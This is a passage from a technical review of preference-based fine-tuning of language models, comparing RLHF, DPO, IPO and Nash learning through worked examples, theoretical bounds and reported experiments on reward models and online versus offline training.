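| one third each | 0.55, 0.62, 0.33 | 0.05, 0.95, <0.001 | 0.33, 0.64, 0.04 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.53, 0.52, 0.28 | 0.65, 0.35, <0.001 | 0.52, 0.44, 0.04 |

Both datasets record the same preferences. B does well in the first because it beats the weakest response by a larger margin, and the first dataset contains more of that response. A developer who adds many poor responses to a dataset can therefore change which of two good responses the policy favours. IPO does not rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption, but its result still depends on μ in this way.

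The choice of comparisons also matters for real reward models. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, using the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct embeddings, and tested them on UltraFeedback. Accuracy was 82.2% after training on UltraFeedback, 78.4% after SHP, and 74% to 75% after the two safety-focused datasets. They attribute much of the difference to how well the training comparisons determine the reward differences that matter in the test. Differences in the original labelers' values may also have contributed, because a single reward model relabelled the test set.

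### Average satisfaction in a mixed population

When users' preferences differ, even perfect knowledge of every preference probability may not reveal which response makes people happiest on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies this problem with a model in which each user has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response. Each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, preferring y to y' with probability σ(k · [u(y) − u(y')]). The constant k, written β in the paper, measures how reliably choices follow utilities. At k = 4.6, a user choosing between responses with utilities 0 and 1 picks the worse one 1% of the time.

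They define the distortion of a method as the worst-case value of

(highest average utility of any allowed policy) / (average utility of the learned policy),

with unlimited comparisons. The allowed policies are those within a given KL divergence of the reference. A distortion of 3 means that in the worst case users get a third of the average utility they could have had.

Some distortion is unavoidable. At k = 4.6, suppose about 19% of users value A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses A and the majority leans slightly the other way, so A ties with every alternative, and the alternatives tie with one another. If each user supplies a single comparison, the data cannot distinguish A from the others, even though its average utility is 2.3 times theirs. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025)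 likewise concludes that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward, and that DPO follows the Borda count instead.

The table gives the bounds that Gölz and colleagues prove, simplified for large k.

| Method | No KL limit | KL limit, responses drawn independently | KL limit, responses drawn in correlated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | between k and k²/4 | at least exponential in k | no bound |
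| Nash learning | k/2 | k/2 | k/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least k/2 | at least k/2 | at least k/2 |

At k = 4.6, the exact formulas guarantee a distortion of at most 2.34 for Nash learning and at most 5.5 for RLHF without a KL limit.

#### How the reference policy makes matters worse

A KL limit hurts RLHF when the data distribution differs greatly from the reference policy. In a version of the paper's example with k = 4.6, 95% of users value A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 5% value only B, at 1. The data consist of 98% C, 1% A and 1% B, but the reference policy splits almost all of its probability between A and B.

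C would be the best response, but the KL limit prevents the policy from reaching it, which leaves A and B. About 70% of people prefer A to B, and A's average utility is 0.21, compared with 0.05 for B. In the data, however, A and B are mostly compared with C. B beats C 5.9% of the time because a small group strongly likes B, while A beats C only 5.0% of the time. The fitted reward is therefore higher for B, and RLHF moves the policy to B even though its average utility is about a quarter of A's. IPO also favors B, since it ranks responses by the same win rates. At k = 10, a similar construction makes A's utility several hundred times B's.

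Without the KL limit, RLHF would choose C, and the misranking of A and B would not matter. The construction also needs data in which the responses the reference policy produces are rarely compared. If developers sample the pairs from the reference policy, the exponential bound no longer applies. The distortion can still reach about k in that case, and Gölz and colleagues leave an upper bound as an open question. These results describe worst cases, so they do not predict how much utility RLHF loses for a typical population.

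### A policy that no other policy beats

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a preference model that reads two responses together, rather than scoring each separately, and outputs the probability that a person prefers one to the other. They look for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons against any other policy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues had considered this objective earlier the same year, and Munos and colleagues studied a version with a KL penalty.

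The search is a game in which two players each choose a policy, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching policies. An equilibrium always exists if policies can choose among responses at random. In the two-thirds cycle, the equilibrium policy produces A, B and C equally often. In the example with the changing winner, it always produces A, whatever μ is, because A beats both alternatives. With unlimited data, the preference model learns the same probabilities however the developers choose the pairs, as long as they include every pair, but with limited data it is less accurate on pairs that appear rarely.

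Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also represents a divided population better. In their example, each of three types of people has a preference about only one pair of responses, and together these preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, RLHF without a KL penalty gives all the probability to the response with the highest Bradley-Terry reward, and a slight shift in the population moves all of it to another response. The equilibrium gives the three responses 34%, 34% and 32%, and these probabilities change smoothly as the population shifts. The KL penalty removes most of this contrast, though. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, RLHF gives the responses 38%, 33% and 29%, because the fitted rewards are close together.

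#### The reference in the regularised game

In the regularised game, each player pays a penalty for leaving the reference policy. A player who chooses π against π' receives

P(π beats π') − β · KL(π, π_ref) + β · KL(π', π_ref).

This game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(w_π(y)/β) / Z,

where w_π(y) is the win rate of y against π itself. The formula is IPO's optimum with the policy in place of μ. The bound on IPO also carries over, so the equilibrium changes the odds between two responses by at most a factor of e^(1/β).

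The reference policy still sets the starting probabilities, as in RLHF, but it now also influences the opponents, because a strongly penalised policy stays close to the reference and so competes against responses like the reference's. In the example with the changing winner, a uniform reference at β = 0.1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. At β = 1, the probabilities are 0.35, 0.37 and 0.28, so B comes first. C again makes up more than a seventh of the opposition, this time because of the reference policy instead of the dataset. Nash learning therefore removes the dependence on μ, but a strong penalty introduces a similar dependence on π_ref.

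The guarantee of Gölz and colleagues also holds in this game. The equilibrium at least ties with every policy that stays as close to the reference, including the one with the highest average utility, and a policy that at least ties with another cannot have a much lower average utility. The argument uses no special property of the KL divergence, so it also covers limits on other divergences, such as χ².

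#### Finding the equilibrium

Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD, after mirror descent, a standard optimisation method. The policy competes against a mixture of itself and the reference,

opponent(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−m) · π_ref(y)^m,

where m is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. Each update raises the probability of responses that beat this opponent. If the policy can be any distribution and every update is exact, its KL divergence from the equilibrium after T updates is at most 8/[β²(T + 1)]. At β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 takes about 8,000 updates. Many older algorithms for such games guarantee convergence only for the average of all past policies, which would require storing or combining many copies of a language model.

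### Online IPO reaches the same equilibrium

The equilibrium resembles IPO's optimum, which suggests a simpler algorithm. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* keeps IPO's squared loss but samples both responses from the current policy and uses a preference model to label them. IPO's optimum depends on μ only through the win rates, and μ is now the policy itself, so a policy that training no longer changes must satisfy the equilibrium formula (Proposition 4.1). The average update also points in the same direction as in self-play, where the policy learns by competing against a copy of itself (Proposition 4.2).

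The same change does not turn DPO into Nash learning. With two responses, online DPO and online IPO produce the same policy only if people have no preference between the responses. If 80% of people prefer one response, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1, online DPO gives that response a probability of 0.80 and online IPO gives it 0.57, the same as their offline versions. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the ordinary RLHF optimum is a stopping point for online DPO.

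IPO-MD combines IPO and Nash-MD by sampling IPO's pairs from Nash-MD's mixture of the policy and the reference, where m is the reference's weight. At m = 0 it is online IPO, and at m = 1 it is ordinary IPO with the reference as the data distribution. In between, it stops at the same policy as Nash-MD with the same m. The mixture of that policy with the reference is an equilibrium for a coefficient of β/(1 − m), which is 14% larger than β at m = 0.125. The policy itself is not quite the equilibrium at the chosen β.

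Sampling whole responses from the exact mixture is impractical because its normalising constant is a sum over all possible texts. The experiments instead mix the two models' predictions one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution.

### Evidence on the practical gain

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* compares these methods on summaries of news articles. The policies have 770 million parameters, and the language model PaLM 2 picks the better summary. Each figure averages nine comparisons between runs with different random seeds. RL stands for reinforcement learning with a reward model, and every other method uses a preference model.

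| Method | Win rate against online DPO | Against Nash-MD | Against RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 60.8% | 62.1% | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | 60.0% | 60.8% | 77.8% |
| Online DPO | – | 52.0% | 72.7% |
| Nash-MD | 48.0% | – | 72.9% |

Online IPO and IPO-MD were nearly tied with each other, at 51.5% to 48.5%, and clearly ahead of the other methods. Their lead does not clearly show that seeking an equilibrium helps, because Nash-MD also seeks one and did no better than online DPO, which does not. The lead may instead come from less noisy training, since online IPO and IPO-MD update the probabilities of both responses in a pair, while Nash-MD updates only one. The comparison with RL is also uneven, because the researchers picked the best checkpoint of every other method by its score against a fixed RL model.

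The experiments of Munos and colleagues, also on summaries with PaLM 2 as the judge, point the same way. Self-play, which has the same average update direction as online IPO, won 48.9% of comparisons with RLHF. Nash-MD won 59.8% at a mixing weight of m = 0.125, but between 50% and 56% at the next three weights. Training only against the fixed SFT model won just 14.8%. A method aimed at the equilibrium was therefore far ahead of reinforcement learning in one experiment, while a method aimed at the same equilibrium was level with it in the other. Munos and colleagues did not tune their settings closely and state that the results do not show either approach to be superior.

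Competing against a policy that improves during training seems to help, since self-play and most of the mixtures easily beat the fixed opponent. The case for Nash learning over RLHF is still mainly theoretical. Neither set of win rates isolates the effect of preference cycles or mixed populations, because a better-trained policy could win these comparisons even if people's preferences fitted the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

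## When do reward-based training and direct losses give different policies?

RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy in theory. In practice, their networks may not be able to represent it, they have to generalise to text unlike their training pairs, and training usually stops short of the optimum. Each of these problems can make the two methods produce different policies, and the problems don't always favour the same method.

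### When the policy cannot express the true reward

A reward function can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per response. Each setting of a policy's weights gives one set of implicit rewards, so a policy with d adjustable weights can reach only a d-dimensional surface in that space. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that, with unlimited Bradley-Terry data, DPO picks the point on this surface closest to the true reward. Distance is measured by the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The closest point therefore depends on how the pairs are sampled, unless the true reward lies on the surface, where its distance is zero under any sampling.

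The paper's example has three responses, called Best, Middle and Worst here, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, so the reference policy is uniform. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are −βθ, βθ and 0. Fitting comparisons of Middle with Worst requires a positive θ, while fitting any comparison that includes Best requires a negative one.

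| Training at β = 1 | Best | Middle | Worst | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all pairs compare Middle with Worst | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, almost all pairs compare Best with Middle | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

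In the second row, DPO makes the best response less likely and the second-best more likely, and the policy ends up worse than the untrained reference. If the other two pairs are equally common, this happens when more than about 65% of the data compares Middle with Worst. RLHF avoids the problem if its reward model can give each response any score, because with unlimited data it can learn the true rewards even from rare pairs. The second stage then finds the best policy that θ allows, and this policy's expected reward can't be lower than the reference's.

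The uniform reference already covers every response, so better data coverage would not help here. It also ranks no pair wrongly, so it meets the condition that Yang and colleagues place on the reference, yet RLHF and DPO still give different policies.

#### A repair that adds free variables

The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, relies on the fact that part of the reward has no effect on a limited policy. When β is large and the policy stays near the reference, the RLHF optimum depends on the reward only through the average of r(y) · ∇log π_ref(y) over the reference's responses. In the example, this average is proportional to Middle's reward minus Best's, so Worst's reward has no effect.

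AuxDPO adds a free number to each response's implicit reward, but allows only combinations of these numbers that have no effect on RLHF. The true rewards (3, 2, 1) then split into implicit rewards of (0.5, −0.5, 0) and free numbers of (2.5, 2.5, 1). Every pair now fits exactly, so how often each pair appears no longer matters. The solution is θ = −0.5/β, which is within about 5% of the exact RLHF value at β = 10 but only half the RLHF value at β = 1. Developers usually train with a β of 0.1 or less, where there is little theoretical assurance.

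For a language model, AuxDPO trains two free numbers per pair and penalises combinations that would affect the RLHF policy. With billions of weights and perhaps tens of thousands of training pairs, the gradients for different responses are probably linearly independent. In that case, the penalty is zero only when all the free numbers are zero, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. Any practical gain would then arise because the penalty is soft, so the free numbers can absorb some of the error on pairs that the network fits badly.

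The reported gains from AuxDPO are large. Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% of the exam questions in MMLU-Pro correctly before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO, 39.3% with AuxDPO and 32.6% with the better of two other variants. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with RLHF, so it doesn't show whether AuxDPO brings the policy closer to the one RLHF would produce.

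### Which network is too weak

Reward models also have limits. Shi and colleagues work out whether reward-based training or direct losses give the better policy under exact optimisation, judging each policy by the objective J with the true reward.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well |
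| Policy cannot | RLHF does at least as well | either can win; they tie if both networks express the same rewards |

Online DPO doesn't always help when the policy is too limited. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which it does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampler designed to make its loss approximate J. But when the reward model and the policy share the same limits, online DPO can use newly sampled pairs to outperform both RLHF and offline DPO.

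In practice, the policy is probably harder to learn than the reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy writes one token at a time and must set each token's probability according to what is likely to follow. Suppose responses have two words, and the reward is 1 if the second word is right and 0 otherwise. The reference writes the right second word 90% of the time after the first word A, but only 10% of the time after B. Although the reward doesn't depend on the first word, the optimal policy at β = 1 multiplies the reference's odds of A against B by (0.9e + 0.1)/(0.1e + 0.9), or about 2.2. The reward model only has to learn which second word is right, while the policy also has to learn how likely the reference is to write it after each first word.

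This extra burden can also mean that DPO needs more data. Shi and colleagues describe a two-token task in which only k of d features affect the reward. After n pairs, a reward model that exploits this sparsity has a squared error of order (k log d)/n. DPO's error is of order d/n, because the reference policy makes many more features relevant. With 50 relevant features out of 1,000, DPO's error is about three times as large, ignoring constants.

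The proof of this advantage needs an estimator that searches over subsets of features, which is impractical when there are many features. For a practical estimator, the guarantee is only of order √(k log d/n). Shi and colleagues prove DPO's lower bound for n above roughly d², where this guarantee is weaker than d/n. The theory therefore leaves open whether practical reward models have this advantage.

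Small experiments on GPT-2-large support this pattern. RLHF did better than online DPO when the first half of the policy's layers was frozen, and worse when most of the reward model was frozen. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, separate reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards as the pairs became scarcer. Shi and colleagues also attribute DPO's win over PPO in the early sentiment experiment to a weak reward model. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat PPO trained on the true reward.

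### Do implicit rewards generalise worse?

A reward model is useful only if it can accurately score responses outside its training pairs. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared DPO's implicit rewards with separate reward models. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

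On the dataset used for training, the separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, practically a tie. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. The differences were modest, and the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and 7% at most. The separate reward model also did better when Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts (from Reddit posts to news articles) or only the responses (by generating new ones with Llama 3).

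Modest differences in reward accuracy had a clear effect when the rewards were used to label new training data. Gemma 2B had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval score of 10.1% after DPO. Lin and colleagues then ran two more rounds of DPO on the model's own responses. The score rose to 13.9% with labels from a separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* separates two possible causes by comparing three kinds of reward, all trained from the same SFT checkpoint on the same pairs: a separate reward model, the total log-probability that a policy gives a response, and DPO's implicit reward, which subtracts the reference's log-probability. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell in that order, as did the quality of the summaries that each reward picked from a large set of samples. Scoring with a policy's token probabilities therefore made the reward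 worse, and subtracting the reference's log-probability made it worse still.

The two studies disagree about familiar data. Lin and colleagues found almost no gap on it, whereas *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* found one there too. If the gap exists on familiar data, poor generalisation to new text is partly caused by some other problem.

### Why a detour through a reward model can help

A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs that trained it. The new responses sampled during RLHF add none, because the reward model labels them. By this argument, two-stage training should at best match a direct loss.

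*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested this with Pythia models on Reddit summaries, using the DPO loss for both kinds of training to rule out differences between optimisers. For the online version, the researchers sampled 25 summaries per prompt and paired the reward model's highest-rated summary with its lowest-rated one. Both versions used the same number of gradient steps and the same settings otherwise. Online DPO scored 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO, even though the researchers had tuned offline DPO until it scored well above earlier published results. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, with no new human labels.

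The paper considers five explanations and finds each of them insufficient.

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples are valuable in themselves | a reward model trained only on the original pairs labels them |
| DPO does not keep the policy close enough to the reference | both versions used the same regularisation, and in earlier work a gap remained after adding a KL penalty to DPO |
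| Extra samples make optimisation easier | nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | online training still improved the DPO policy when all the original pairs came from the SFT model |
| Reward models generalise better to new text | they do, but they are already more accurate on familiar text |

The paper favours the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, which is called a generation-verification gap. Neural networks often need fewer examples to learn a simpler function, so a reward model can learn a simple rule for judging, which reinforcement learning then turns into a policy. This limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. Training a reward model first in effect adds the assumption that the reward is simple, though it adds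 no information about preferences.

One piece of evidence is that reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as reward models of the same size. The researchers also predicted that the online advantage would disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing, and tested two. On two-word summaries, which need hardly any planning, online training gained about one point at most. On the other task, which scored summaries by ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, it gained nothing. A model that can judge by this measure must know the human summary, so it could also write it.

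Both predictions came true, but other explanations would have led to the same predictions. A fixed dataset covers a much larger share of plausible two-word summaries than of full-length ones, so better coverage could also have closed the gap. On the ROUGE-L task, a reward model that has not memorised the human summaries is inaccurate, and optimising for an inaccurate reward shouldn't help under any theory. The generation-verification gap hypothesis also implies that the online lead will vanish with enough data, but the lead stayed roughly constant across the dataset sizes tested. The hypothesis fits all the results in the paper, but no experiment has yet separated it from the other explanations.

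### What fresh samples contribute

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a separate paper from the one on GPO, had already compared online and offline training with the same loss. It used IPO on T5 models with 770 million parameters, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, even though only offline training had its settings searched.

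They then recorded every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. On most of the datasets, this policy did little better than ordinary offline training, even though it saw exactly the same data as the online policy. Without the shuffling, its updates would have been identical to the online run's. Light shuffling did no harm, so the pairs have to come from a policy close to the current one, but not necessarily from the current one itself.

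Training on better responses didn't help the offline policy. When both responses in each pair came from a strong policy at the end of online training, the offline policy improved only slightly over the SFT model. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked much better. How close the pairs were to the starting policy mattered most.

A possible reason is that IPO's penalty on squared margins pushes in the same direction as the KL divergence only when the pairs come from the current policy, so shuffling the data removes this agreement. Tang and colleagues also tried plain fine-tuning on the better of two responses, which uses no reference policy. Shuffled data then worked about as well as online training, as this explanation would predict.

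Offline policies were also better at telling good responses from bad ones than at writing good ones. On the fixed pairs, their implicit rewards agreed with the preference model 60% to 70% of the time, compared with less than half the time for the online policies, but the online policies wrote better responses. Increasing policy size to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the online policies' lead only slowly.

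### PPO against DPO

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) is the most cited comparison of the two standard methods, PPO and DPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues trained Llama models of up to 34 billion parameters. They also tested iterative DPO, which generates new responses each round, labels them and uses the latest policy as the next reference.

| Task | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
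| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS, introductory programming problems solved | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems solved | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On dialogue, fresh responses account for more than half of PPO's lead over DPO. When GPT-4 compared the outputs directly, PPO beat DPO by 42% to 30% and iterative DPO by 36% to 28%; the rest were ties. PPO and iterative DPO did equally well on safety, but PPO's responses were more helpful.

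Both methods' results depended heavily on how Xu and colleagues set them up. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO produced safe responses only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning that model on the safe responses in the preference data before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe then raised it to 95.8%, but made the responses less helpful.

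PPO's results on code depended just as much on tuning. A basic version with a batch size of 64 solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, far fewer than the SFT model or iterative DPO, so a team that stopped there would have concluded that DPO was better. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly moving reference policy to 44.4%.

The code experiments also gave the two methods different data. PPO received test results on its own programs as a reward throughout training. For iterative DPO on APPS, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem and, when none was correct, used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response. The model might never have written such a solution, and Tang and colleagues found offline training weakest in that situation. The large gap on code therefore can't be attributed to the DPO loss alone.

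### Tuning, data or algorithm?

Tuning explains most of the published differences between direct losses used on fixed pairs. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method separately and found that the alternatives to DPO did about as well as DPO or worse. To make the comparison fair, they added a β to ORPO and to a similar method, ASFT, and moved the fine-tuning term of both into a separate first stage. Losses that measured a response against the reference performed about the same as those that used its odds.

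The choice between pairwise and pointwise losses did matter. Pairwise losses such as DPO, IPO and SimPO depend on the difference between two responses, while pointwise losses such as ASFT raise or lower the probability of each response separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the advantage of pairwise losses to biases that affect every response to a given prompt. Such a bias cancels when a loss compares two responses to the same prompt, but a pointwise loss has to fit it. The methods differed mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty, and the comparison did not include online training.

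Online training has a more lasting advantage. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, changing only the source of the pairs moved the win rate by 10 to 12 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that switching from DPO to IPO on the same pairs moved scores by at most 1.4 points. The tasks differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but for chat and summarisation the source of the responses seems to matter far more than the choice between well-tuned pairwise losses. The reason is less certain, because online training introduces both responses close to the current policy and a reward model that ranks responses more accurately than the policy does. For code, nobody has yet separated the effect of the algorithm from the effects of data and tuning.

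| Source of divergence | Method it hurts | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy cannot express the true reward | DPO | three-response example; GPT-2 tests by Shi and colleagues | a larger policy; balanced pairs; possibly AuxDPO |
| Reward model cannot express the true reward | RLHF | proofs and GPT-2 tests by Shi and colleagues | a larger reward model, or a direct loss |
| Few pairs, and a reward that is simpler than the policy | DPO | indirect: *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and small tests by Shi and colleagues | a separate reward model |
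| New prompts or responses unlike the training pairs | both, DPO's implicit reward more | Lin and colleagues | labels from a separate reward model; new human comparisons |
| Fixed pairs far from the current policy | offline direct losses | Tang and colleagues; Xu and colleagues | pairs from the SFT model at first, then from the current policy |
| Unequal tuning | whichever method gets less of it | PPO's results on code; Gorbatovski and colleagues | an equally thorough search for each method |
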